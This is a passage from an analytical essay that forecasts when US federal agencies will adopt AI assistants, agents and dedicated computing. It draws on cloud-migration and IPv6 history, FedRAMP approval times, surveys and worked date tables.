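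The large share of early-stage projects could be a sign of rapid growth, as Brookings interprets it, or a sign that projects stall, as cloud migrations did when agencies started them without a date for retiring the old system. Knowing what share of 2024's pilots were in operation by 2025 would settle the question. That requires following each project from one list to the next, but some agencies give their projects no permanent identifier, and OMB left the identifiers out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name, roughly half of the 2024 list. This method would miss any project that an agency renamed when it left the pilot stage, so the matched half may not be typical.

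#### Changed definitions and missing safeguards

The definition of a risky use changed between the two lists. Under Biden, agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Under Trump, they flag "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. The share of uses flagged fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number flagged rose from 351 to 445.

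Among the matched uses, 175 kept their flag, 32 lost it and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. These changes are too few to explain why flagged uses grew by 27% while the whole list grew by 69%. Agencies may be adding AI mainly to low-stakes work, as they did with cloud. But the narrower definition also applies to new entries, and nobody can tell how many of those the old definition would have flagged.

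For each high-impact use, agencies are supposed to report on testing before launch, an assessment of its effects, monitoring and ways to appeal. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses are missing at least some of this information. In some cases, agencies may have taken these steps without reporting them. But agencies also used hundreds of cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, so some may well have skipped the safeguards themselves. Forecasters should not assume that a "deployed" use is permanent, since the agency may have to pause it if OMB starts enforcing the requirement.

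#### What the list leaves out

The inventory is a poor measure of frontier AI. Its entries include predictive modelling and pattern recognition, which agencies used long before ChatGPT. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report certain widely used commercial AI separately, in consolidated form. An agency that gives a chat assistant to 80,000 people may therefore add nothing to the 3,611 entries, while a pilot with six users adds one. The inventory also omits anything the Department of Government Efficiency built and anything an agency cannot make public.

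The entries are self-reported, and some offices told Brookings they were unsure what to include. GAO found similar problems in 2023, when it examined the lists of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them supply missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

OMB had not published a 2026 inventory by early December 2026. The previous one was also late. According to FedScoop, agencies were due to send their lists to OMB by 4 November 2025 and post them by 2 December, but the first deadline fell during the government shutdown, and the combined list did not appear until April 2026. Forecasters this winter are therefore working with lists that agencies compiled about a year ago, before FedRAMP authorised ChatGPT Enterprise in April 2026 and before GPT-5.6 or any Fable model existed.

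### Asking the employees

Surveys pick up the everyday use of assistants that the inventory misses. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup survey results for the last quarter of 2025.

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Used it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Said their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

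The share of public employees who had used AI at work rose from 17% in the spring of 2023 to 28% a year later, or about ten percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach half by the autumn of 2026.

The four-point gap in frequent use probably understates how far government trails comparable employers, though it already looks small beside the record on cloud. Office workers use AI most, and they make up a larger share of the public workforce than of the private one. In finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently, almost double the public-sector rate, compared with 19% in retail. A benefits agency has more in common with an insurer than with a retailer. However, the survey's public sector includes state as well as federal workers, and Gallup's figures don't show whether federal civilian staff use AI more than the rest.

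Support from managers seems to matter as much as access to AI. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers strongly supported it used it frequently, compared with 37% where support was low. Some of that difference may arise because managers are more likely to encourage a tool that their team already finds useful.

*Gallup*, a post by PSHRA, an association of public-sector personnel managers, summarises Gallup's 2026 update for all US employees without separating government from business. Half of the 23,717 employees surveyed used AI at least occasionally, up from 46% the quarter before, and 28% used it several times a week or more. If the 46% refers to the end of 2025, it is higher than both the public and the private figure for the same quarter, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole workforce. Gallup may have left some workers out of the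 sector comparison or weighted it differently. The discrepancy is three points or more, about as large as the gap between government and business, so that gap could be an artefact of the method.

A survey by Oliver Giesecke of the Hoover Institution found lower numbers than Gallup's. A quarter of public employees used generative AI for work, and one in six (17%) used it every week. Giesecke asked only about generative AI, while Gallup asked about AI of any kind, which may account for most of the difference in overall use. Gallup's figure for regular use is close to Giesecke's, at 21%, and the Pentagon's count of near-daily users on its own platform is also one in six. If routine use means half the staff using AI every week, the public sector was less than halfway there at the end of 2025.

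### What agencies have adopted, layer by layer

Staff assistants have spread fastest. HHS, one of the largest civilian departments, offers OpenAI's models to its whole staff. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (October 2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, that weekly users of the government version have risen eightfold since February, and that use in federal civilian agencies has risen 20-fold in a year. Anthropic published neither starting figure, and a 20-fold rise from a few hundred people would still leave a small number of users. It had also just sold to agencies at a discount, which gave it a strong reason to present the growth favourably. Rapid growth is still believable, given introductory prices of a dollar and the steady rise in Gallup's series.

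The government versions of these assistants do less than the commercial ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies have only the chat mode, and its web search uses stored copies of pages instead of the live web. An agency that already has the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise cannot convert it, so OpenAI has to move the staff and their conversations to a new workspace, where the agency sets everything up again. This takes perhaps weeks and is far less work than migrating off a 50-year-old system.

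Agencies can readily get AI models to call from their own software, but there is less evidence that they use them. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell approved access, and OpenAI lets an agency convert an existing account for this purpose. The inventory lists at most 1,500 operational uses, which is an upper limit for this layer because many of them rely on older kinds of AI. Approval in this layer also spreads one agency at a time. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity's certificate, the first of its class under FedRAMP's new process, initially allowed only GSA and the Agriculture Department to use its products.

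Agencies have barely started using agents connected to their records, and missing tools explain only part of that. Amazon's May 2025 approval covered its software for building agents, so agencies have been able to build them on approved infrastructure for a year and a half. Microsoft offered its equivalent in Azure Government only in September 2026. Ready-made agents are arriving even later. When FedRAMP authorised ChatGPT Enterprise in April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said agencies would soon be able to use its Codex coding agent through their government workspaces. OpenAI's later help page lists the desktop version as available only to some customers, with others due in the autumn. GPT-5.6, by contrast, took one day to become available. Anthropic made its government assistant generally available around the start of October, but *Claude for Government is now generally available* still describes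 its coding agent and its tools for Microsoft 365 as in early access.

No civilian agency has published how many AI agents can change its records. The closest evidence is the Social Security Administration's inventory, which lists 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing. But such an entry could be anything from a program that sorts letters to one that edits a claim.

Government-only clouds, the part of the fourth layer that civilian agencies mainly use, fall between assistants and agents. They get new models within about two months when the supplier gives them priority, as with GPT-5.6, but otherwise can be left with a model that is five months old. An agency that can use a supplier's approved commercial service avoids most of that wait, so its choice of cloud may now affect the age of its models more than FedRAMP does.

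## Deciding which cloud delays apply to AI

Civilian agencies can now get a new model within days of its release, but they have barely started connecting AI agents to their records. Some causes of the slow move to the cloud have therefore weakened while others remain, so a forecast has to treat them separately. Vaintrob, Brookings and ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley have all compared AI with earlier government technology, but they draw different lessons.

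### A constant lag and a growing gap

Vaintrob argues that most causes of slow adoption are unrelated to AI and will persist: scarce technical staff, tight funding, complicated purchasing, old systems and weak incentives for officials. AI adds a need for well-organised data. Vaintrob's evidence from April 2025 was that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department also accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for civilian agencies.

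Firms, meanwhile, earn profits and experience from adopting AI early, and both make the next adoption easier. The rest of the argument is arithmetic. If C(t) is the capability of the best model at time t, and an agency always runs L months late, then

gap = C(t) − C(t − L)

If capability rises by a steady 2 points a month on some index, an agency with a 12-month lag is 24 points behind. If the rate doubles to 4 points a month, the same lag puts it 48 points behind. The agency has to halve its lag each time the rate doubles to keep the gap at 24 points.

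The lag in supplying models has fallen much faster than that. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted flagship releases from seven AI companies and found that the average interval between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. Agencies waited 4.6 months for GPT-4 in 2023, long enough at that year's pace for three more flagship releases, but only one day for GPT-5.6. It is therefore wrong to assume a constant lag for assistants. The assumption is more plausible for agents, because the staff shortages, old systems and weak incentives on Vaintrob's list are the causes that have changed least.

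Vaintrob writes that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalls, the government takes more direct control of AI development, or adoption becomes a top national priority. The last has come closest to happening.

### Delay followed by a rush

Vaintrob also expects that slow adoption now will make rushed adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate keeps building, and a public failure or a sudden change in an administration's priorities would force agencies to catch up with less time for security and testing. By then, they might have fewer suppliers to bargain with and more powerful models to test.

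Online commenters on the essay questioned this step. One objected that the essay gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, and asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies rush to buy the technology that had just failed. Vaintrob replied that the failures would be the government's own, such as a breach that embarrassed an administration into modernising quickly. This explains how a rush could start, but not how likely one is. Another commenter thought governments might find AI easier to adopt than small businesses do, because they hold a lot of data and can afford the upfront cost of specialised models. Vaintrob answered that the data has to be accessible and often isn't, as with the IRS's tax records. A third commenter said that contractors adopt AI faster than the agencies they work for, which fits the large share of working AI projects that contractors helped to build.

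The cloud record has one clear example of the kind of rush Vaintrob fears. After the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, agencies rushed to install Microsoft's free security upgrade.

The closest test for AI had the opposite result. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that hackers could use it to break into sensitive government and industry systems. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told officials in an email that the government was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to the Miami Herald. OMB was not planning any policy change to give agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether any agencies had early access, so some may have. But Anthropic did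 not open a Mythos model to verified government security teams in Amazon's GovCloud until the end of November, more than seven months later.

The alarm in this case was about the model itself, so caution was the natural response. A breach of government systems might have sped up adoption instead. FedRAMP's rules would allow a quick reaction, because under *Significant Change Notifications* a vendor dealing with an emergency can make even a major change to an approved service before sending the notices and assessment. A forecast should therefore include a small chance that a crisis suddenly speeds up some adoption, mainly in cybersecurity.

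### Haste and slowness in the same record

Dudley, writing for ProPublica, thinks the government moved to the cloud too quickly for anyone to check the vendors. The Obama administration promoted cloud computing in nearly the same language that the Trump administration now uses for AI. Besides Microsoft's free upgrade and the GCC High review, Dudley cites a "back channel" at FedRAMP. Vendors pay their own assessors, so FedRAMP set up the channel to let assessors raise concerns that they would not put in official reports for fear of losing clients.

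FedRAMP now says it runs with "an absolute minimum of support staff". Dudley thinks agencies are back where they were before the programme existed, each responsible for vetting its own products and often without the staff to do it.

This is compatible with the 15 years of slow migration that GAO recorded, because the two accounts concern different kinds of adoption. GCC High is rented email and office software, which Justice could deploy without first rewriting old code. Most of GAO's evidence of slowness concerns core systems that agencies had to rebuild or replace. A single department can adopt the first kind hastily and the second very slowly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that this can happen when nobody senior is clearly responsible for the decisions, because adoption then swings between underuse and uncontrolled experimentation.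 The paper synthesizes earlier work and does not test the idea.

Even FedRAMP's reform looks fast to some people and slow to others. Will quotes FedRAMP as saying that its progress has felt "overwhelmingly fast" to many people in government, yet FedRAMP took more than 17 months to go from announcing the new process to issuing its first entry-level certificate.

Dudley's evidence supports forecasting early start dates for anything an agency can rent and switch on. It also supports forecasting a higher chance that an agency later has to pause or replace what it adopted. How much higher is unclear, because Dudley investigated one vendor in depth and did not measure how often hasty adoptions fail.

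### Less time to plan

According to Brookings, AI differs from earlier technologies mainly in how fast it changes. Agencies could plan, pilot and expand the earlier ones over several years, reasonably confident that the product would stay much the same. An AI pilot that starts today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

This is certainly true of budgets. If an agency must request money 18 months before the fiscal year starts and a new model comes out every four months, four models will come out before the agency can spend the first dollar, and seven before the fiscal year ends.

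The claim is weaker for pilots. A new model makes the old one obsolete, along with the workarounds staff built for its weaknesses, but the cleaned data, connections to other systems and official permissions remain usable. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude is an example. Pilots may also get shorter. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Joe Croghan, an informatics official at the National Institutes of Health, said AI now brings projects to the point of failure within days instead of months. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress called AI "more like a utility than a capital investment", and an agency that buys it that way loses little when the model changes. An agency that pays a contractor to customise one model could lose most of its money.

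Brookings also reports complaints made to the White House science office that FedRAMP, ATOs and the federal purchasing rules assume software rarely changes. FedRAMP had begun to fix its part two months before Brookings published, with its new procedure for changes, but the complaints about ATOs and the purchasing rules still stand.

### Approved services and no migration

When Kundra ordered agencies to move to the cloud in 2010, FedRAMP did not exist and few agencies had a cloud contract. AI arrived after agencies had spent more than a decade approving cloud suppliers, and a model can inherit much of that approval.

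FedRAMP has also sped up approval for some AI services. In August 2025, it began to prioritise chat services for routine use by federal workers, provided that at least five large agencies wanted the service or the agencies' technology chiefs recommended it (FedRAMP, 2025). The vendor also had to be able to meet the requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list, and OpenAI planned to finish the low-impact process by early November. It announced approval at the moderate level on 27 April 2026, just over eight months after the priority process opened (OpenAI). In late 2024, a new vendor could expect approval to take two to three years. But FedRAMP restricted the priority process to conversational tools, so it does little for agents that act on records.

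Purchasing has changed in a similar way. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA launched the cheap AI deals because agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". For the first two layers, agencies can therefore skip the initial wait for a contract and most of the wait for approval.

Agencies can also skip the migration and add a model to their own software one task at a time. Croghan said his institute used AI for personal productivity a year ago and has since turned to purpose-built applications. He also said that a research body tolerates more risk than most agencies, so one year is probably fast for a move from the first layer to the second.

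The advantage ends when the work has to fit around an organisation's own systems. In *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, published by the think tank CSIS, Goel and Pearl argue that AI is exposing the limits of the rental model that suited earlier software. Outside software development, they say, integrated AI products rarely work straight out of the box, and industrial firms often need a custom mix of software, hardware and reorganisation. They are writing about private companies, but an agency with a 50-year-old database is unlikely to have an easier time.

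### Models that change within months

Approval times matter more for AI than they did for cloud because the product improves while the agency waits. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, and each model needs 12 months of approval. Users get the month-0 model in month 12, when the models from months 4, 8 and 12 are already on sale. They are three models behind and stay three behind. If the company can instead update an approved service within one month, users are one model behind for one month in every four and up to date for the other three. On average,

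models behind = approval time ÷ time between releases

This formula assumes that the company submits every model on release. If it waits for each model to clear before submitting the next, users fall further behind. They get the month-0 model in month 12 and keep it until month 24, by which time five newer models are out.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As a rough conversion from models to capability, the last column below counts each missed model as 8 points.

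| How users get a new model | Time per model | Models behind | Index points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update inside an approved service | 1 month | 1 for a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 8 for a quarter of the time |
| Old change request, quick case | 3 to 4 months | 1 for at least three quarters of the time | 8 for at least three quarters of the time |
| Full approval, every model submitted at release | 12 months | 3 | 24 |
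| Full approval, one model after another | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 24 to 40 |

The quick case comes from Ignyte, a compliance company. Software vendors reported times of up to 12 months for the same procedure. After a 12-month approval, an agency's staff would be using a weaker model than the best one anyone can download for free.

Four months between models is a reasonable assumption. The investor Tunguz found a median of about 3.5 months between large improvements in the best available model, in data starting in November 2025. Counting every flagship release gives a shorter interval of about eight weeks per company, based on Segreto's figures of 23 releases from seven companies in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 12-month approval leaves users six or seven models behind. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress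 when they aren't. The 3.5-month figure is better because it counts only large improvements.

How much harm the gap does depends on the work. Tunguz names software architecture and security design as the clearest cases where the best model is worth its price. A model from last year can summarise a report well, so a three-model gap would do little harm to an office that uses AI for summaries. The same gap could badly hurt an agency's cyber defenders if their attackers had the newest model.

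Some agencies choose to accept a gap. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, allows only specific models so that it can trust what they will produce, according to Will. An agency that keeps one model for two years ends up six models behind, even if every supplier's update clears on the day of release.

### Behaviour that is hard to audit

Brookings argues that people could ultimately understand and audit cloud computing and earlier software, whereas even a model's developers may not know why it gave an answer. This slightly overstates the contrast, because FedRAMP's reviewers could not get encryption diagrams from Microsoft. But Microsoft's engineers could in principle have drawn those diagrams, and nobody can yet explain a language model's answer in a comparable way.

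Agencies therefore have to rely on testing, and good general scores are a poor substitute. Xavier cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that leading models excel at difficult tasks but still fail at some that look simpler, such as certain kinds of counting. An agency has to test each model on its own cases and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. If the tests take longer than the four months between releases, the agency falls behind even on an approved service. Cloud migrations had no real equivalent of this repeated work, so the cloud record can't be used to estimate how long it takes.

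For drafting, agencies can avoid most of the problem because an employee reads the text before using it. That safeguard is weakening. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted to keep people involved (Will).

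Staff shortages slowed the move to the cloud, but they could speed up the use of AI, because an agency with too few people to check an agent's work may let it run unchecked. Rojas was giving a personal view, and the shortage of people to build and connect agents still slows the work. But a forecast that assumes staff shortages only slow adoption could predict some agents' arrival too late and miss the added risk of failure when they run unchecked.

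### Stronger political pressure

Kundra gave agencies up to 18 months to move three services of their choice to the cloud. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set a far harder target for AI. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials are to base future funding mainly on how much people use each AI system and what it achieves. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

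ChatGPT took nearly seven months to reach GenAI.mil. Its supplier was new to the platform, so the 30-day target may be easier to meet for updates to models already there. The memo also promised leading models to all three million staff at every classification level, but the secret and top-secret networks apparently still lacked them in September. An order from the top evidently shortens some waits, but even under pressure the Pentagon took several times longer than its target.

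The same memo helped cause the Pentagon's largest reversal. Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military work. Weeks later the department fell out with Anthropic over that condition and began removing Claude. Political pressure can therefore end the use of a particular model even while it speeds up adoption in general.

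Civilian agencies are under pressure from the White House too, but they also serve a public that distrusts AI. Brookings cites Pew Research Center polling in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, up from 37% four years earlier. Voters will notice if a model is used to refuse them benefits, whereas they rarely noticed which data centre held their tax return. White House pressure should therefore speed up adoption most for assistants and least for agents that help decide individual cases.

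### The delays layer by layer

The table applies these judgements to a US agency buying from a supplier already approved for government use. A company new to government still faces the full review. The last row covers governments outside the US.

| Cloud delay | Staff assistants | Models called by agency software | Agents connected to records | Classified and dedicated computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
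| Contracts and budgets | Partly: agencies can start at once, but metered bills may outgrow their budgets | Partly: existing cloud contracts cover the model, but bills vary with use | Partly: the model is easy to buy, but the integration work needs an ordinary contract | Partly: suppliers pay for construction, but agencies need money to use the machines |
| Security approval | Not at all: suppliers add models to approved services | Partly: the agency must still authorise its own software | Fully: an official has to approve access to each system | Partly: the network already has approval, but each new model needs testing on it |
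| Old systems and data | Not at all: staff supply the text | Partly: some software needs data from old systems | Fully if agents change records, partly if they read a copy | Partly: assistants need no migration, but agents may |
| Scarce skills | Partly: staff need only basic training | Partly: contractors can write much of the code | Fully: the work needs people who know both the model and the database | Fully: staff also need security clearances |
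| Officials' caution | Partly: a person usually checks the result | Partly: it depends on what the answers decide | Fully: an error can change someone's case | Partly: leaders have ordered speed, but an official still accepts the risk |
| Waiting for new machines | Not at all: public clouds already have them | Not at all: same reason | Partly: running many agents takes a lot of computing | Fully: suppliers have to build the extra capacity |
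| Objections to foreign suppliers | Partly: strict governments restrict email and documents | Partly: local processing may be enough | Fully for core registers under rules like the Dutch ones | Fully: the government needs a model on machines it controls |

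## Turning the cloud record into a dated forecast

Forecasting AI adoption one stage at a time gives better dates than counting the intervals between cloud milestones forward from ChatGPT's release, though several of the stage lengths are still guesses. Counting forward is the quickest way to use the cloud record, but two of the three AI dates it gives are already wrong by years.

### Copying the cloud timeline

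Amazon began renting computing power through its EC2 service in August 2006. In December 2010, the White House ordered agencies to use the cloud. FedRAMP began operating in June 2012, and in April 2019 GAO reported that 11% of IT investments would use cloud services that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Cloud milestone | Time since the previous one | Same milestone for AI | What has happened |
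|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | 4 years 4 months | March 2027 | OMB ordered faster AI use in April 2025 |
| Working security programme | 1 year 6 months | September 2028 | Agencies had an approved service with GPT-4 in August 2023 |
| 11% of IT investments | 6 years 10 months | July 2035 | Nobody publishes this figure for AI |

The forecast's first date, for a White House order, was 23 months too late. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued on 3 April 2025, told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and gave the largest ones 180 days to write a strategy for using more AI. In the White House's announcement (2025), Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI. The memo replaced a March 2024 memo from the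 Biden administration, and a forecaster who counts that earlier memo as the order would find the date three years too late. The time between a product's release and a White House order depends mostly on what a president wants, and the cloud record is little help in predicting that.

The second date was about five years too late because AI companies could use an existing security programme. It was still 27 months too late on a stricter test, which used the date FedRAMP opened its faster process to every vendor. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that opening in June 2026.

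The third date is harder to judge. Surveys found that 17% of public employees had used AI at work by the spring of 2023, but that is a share of people, and the cloud figure is a share of IT investments. Comparing the number of AI uses with the number of IT investments gives only a rough match, because one investment can contain several AI uses, the two counts cover different agencies, and many of the uses rely on older kinds of AI. Agencies had at most about 1,500 AI uses in full operation in 2025, and the 16 agencies in GAO's cloud audit had 6,157 IT investments. If the two counts were comparable, the share would be 24%, and agencies would have passed the 2035 milestone at least nine years early.

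The cloud figure is also a weak basis for the forecast, because GAO found that agencies reported it inconsistently. Leaving out the Defense Department moves both the cloud milestone and the AI date about three years earlier, which puts the AI date at 2032.

### A better procedure

Both failed dates come from treating a whole interval of cloud history as one block, although some of its causes no longer apply. A forecaster can avoid this in five steps.

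1. Choose the layer of AI infrastructure, the kind of agency and the threshold that counts as adoption.
2. Keep only the cloud stages that still cause delay for that layer.
3. Decide which stages can run at the same time.
4. Adjust the length of each stage for what has changed since the cloud.
5. Work out a low, a central and a high date.

Most of the disagreement about AI agents in government comes from forecasters not defining their terms first. FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) reports that 82% of government organisations have deployed agents, a figure from research by the market analyst IDC for Salesforce, which sells them. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 agents already run autonomously at the agency, which manages military supplies. In October 2026 the government's personnel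 office opened a chatbot that answers questions about federal workforce data, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). That data is public, so a mistake would embarrass the office but not alter anyone's file. Without a definition, all three could count as "agents connected to records".

### Agents that change records

This forecast is for a civilian agency in the middle of the 24 largest. The agency counts as having adopted when an AI agent can change records in one of its main case systems and staff rely on that agent every week. The forecast period starts in December 2026.

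Two of the delays in cloud adoption don't apply to frontier AI, because agencies can already buy models cheaply and software for building agents has had approval since May 2025. Five stages remain, and the lengths given for them below are illustrative.

| Stage | Low (months) | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to do it | 0 | 6 | 12 | Guess |
| Finding money and signing an integration contract | 3 | 9 | 18 | Existing contract at the low end, a full budget round at the high end |
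| Connecting the system and cleaning its data | 6 | 12 | 24 | Guess |
| Security approval | 4 | 8 | 12 | FedRAMP's old procedure for changes |
| Trial until staff rely on it | 3 | 6 | 12 | Guess |
| Total with overlap | 13 | 35 | 66 | |
| Date | January 2028 | November 2029 | June 2032 | |

The total assumes that the security review starts halfway through the connection work, when there is something to test. The central case is therefore

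6 + 9 + max(12, 6 + 8) + 6 = 35 months

where the maximum picks whichever finishes later, the connection work or the review. Adding the five stages end to end would give 41 months. In the high column the same mistake adds a full year.

The trial could easily last longer than six months. An agent that decides benefits claims would count as high-impact, and under OMB's 2025 memo the agency must stop using such AI if it cannot adequately reduce the risks. A cautious official may also run the agent alongside human staff for a year, to see how it performs during a tax season or an enrolment period.

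Changing one stage at a time shows which guesses affect the date most. If the connection work takes 24 months and everything else stays at its central value, the date slips by ten months. A full budget round adds nine months. The slowest security review, at 12 months instead of eight, adds only four. For this layer, a forecaster would learn more from one agency's account of how long it took to clean its data than from studying FedRAMP, which gets most of the attention in arguments about slow adoption.

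The table also assumes that the agent can work on the old system. If the agency has to replace that system first, the replacement takes up most of the total time, because agencies have typically needed six to eight years for it. If it takes seven years, and purchase and approval happen during that time, the total is 6 + 84 + 6 = 96 months, which gives a date of December 2034.

A forecaster who doesn't know the agency well enough to choose between the two cases has to combine them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agency needs a replacement, and a 10% chance of falling outside each end of the table's range. The agency then has a 50% chance of having adopted by the date when 71% of the no-replacement cases have finished, since 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71. If the dates follow a bell curve, that is about January 2031. The low date moves to the spring of 2028 and the high date to 2035. The 30% is a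 guess, and it affects the forecast more than anything in the table. At 10%, the central date would be around the spring of 2030.

An agent that only reads a copy of the records arrives only a little sooner, because the agency still has to decide, find the money and sign a contract. Building and cleaning the copy takes nine months, approval four and the trial three, which brings the total to 27 months, or March 2029.

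### Dedicated computing

Most of the wait for classified and government-dedicated computing is for construction. The threshold here is an agency routinely running many AI agents all day on secret data in a newly built government data centre. Agencies can pass easier thresholds earlier, as the military did when it put Claude into Maven.

The table starts with the timeline for Amazon's new data centres and adds the time needed to move the first work onto them. The durations are again illustrative.

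| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon breaks ground | January 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Buildings and power | 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Installing the chips | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Approving a model | during installation | 7 months | 7 months |
| Moving the first work across | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Date | January 2029 | October 2030 | April 2033 |

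The budget cycle adds no delay if agencies plan ahead, because they can request money while the data centres are being built. To pay for machines that become available in April 2030, an agency needs the money in its fiscal 2030 budget, which it will start drafting around April 2028. For the low date, it would need to request the money in the budget it starts drafting around April 2027. An agency that waits until the data centre is finished to ask will add up to 18 months.

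The range is narrower than the one for agents, but that is probably misleading because it rests on one company's plan. If Amazon builds much less than it announced, large-scale use on secret data could slip well past 2033 or depend on another supplier. OMB's 2025 memo excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so pressure on this layer has to come from the Pentagon's own orders.

### A second precedent: IPv6

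A forecaster should test the dates from the cloud record against a second case. The closest in age and scale is the federal move to Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6), a scheme for numbering devices on the internet. Its predecessor, IPv4, has been in use since 1983 and allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which have run out. The White House ordered the moves to both the cloud and IPv6, and both applied to every agency and required changes to old systems.

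OMB first ordered agencies to move to IPv6 in August 2005, giving them until June 2008 to enable it on their main networks. It issued further deadlines in September 2010 and in November 2020, with *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (2020).

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public websites, email and similar services | September 2012 | Nearly 20% of tested domains working |
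| Internal software that contacts public servers | September 2014 | OMB was still telling late agencies to finish in 2020 |
| 20% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone | September 2023 | The tax service (IRS) missed it |
| 80% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone | September 2025 | No agency had announced reaching it by October 2025 |

Four days before the 2012 deadline, 11% of 1,498 government domains worked with IPv6 and 54% showed no progress, according to CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline*. The White House turned on IPv6 for 27 of its domains on 27 September, and the working share was close to 20% soon afterwards, according to Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012). One person interviewed for that article still thought the mandate had gone well compared with earlier ones.

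Agencies did worse on the later targets. Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had missed the 20% target, and the IRS resisted a recommendation to reach 50% by the next deadline (FedScoop's *Tax watchdog says IRS hasn't completed key IPv6 modernization requirements*). At a webinar covered by FedScoop, Robert Sears told other agencies that they might miss the 80% target but would eventually reach it through normal equipment replacement. In HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force takes the lack of any announcement by October 2025 as a strong sign that agencies fell well short. This is an inference, but an agency that had reached 80% would have had good reason to announce it.

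According to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2020), the Defense Department started moving to IPv6 three times. It abandoned the first attempt, begun in about 2003, over security risks and a lack of trained staff. It began a second after OMB's 2010 order but soon dropped it. The third began in April 2017, and by March 2020 the department had completed six of the 18 tasks due by then. Officials admitted that their timetable had been optimistic, and said they had thought the deadlines reasonable until they started the work. A later study for the department estimated that the move would cost $558 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2030.

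The former task force co-chair blames slow IPv6 adoption on old systems, tight budgets, scarce skills, incomplete vendor products, officials' caution and a lack of penalties for missing deadlines. Most of these also slowed cloud adoption, which makes it more likely that they slow government adoption of any technology, including AI agents. Incomplete vendor products are a less familiar cause. Some supported IPv6 on paper but lacked features agencies needed, much as the government editions of AI assistants lack features of the commercial ones.

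The IPv6 record supports a central date for agents well after 2027. Two years after a clear order, about four fifths of public domains still didn't work over IPv6, and switching on a website is much easier than letting software edit case files. The record also suggests that the table's high date of June 2032 is too early. Doubling the central estimate of 35 months, as the Pentagon's two large cloud competitions would suggest, gives October 2032. Tripling it, in line with the six tasks completed out of 18, gives September 2035, which is close to the high date that allows for replacing the old system.

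But agencies had much less reason to hurry with IPv6 than they have with AI agents. A claims officer sees no benefit from a new numbering scheme, and agencies could run both protocols for years without complaints. An agent that clears a backlog has supporters inside the agency from its first week. IPv6 is therefore a better guide to how late the last agencies will finish than to when a typical one will start. For a threshold such as "agents work in 80% of core systems", the IPv6 record suggests allowing 20 years, although a forecast that long is not very informative about a technology changing this fast.

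### Four common errors

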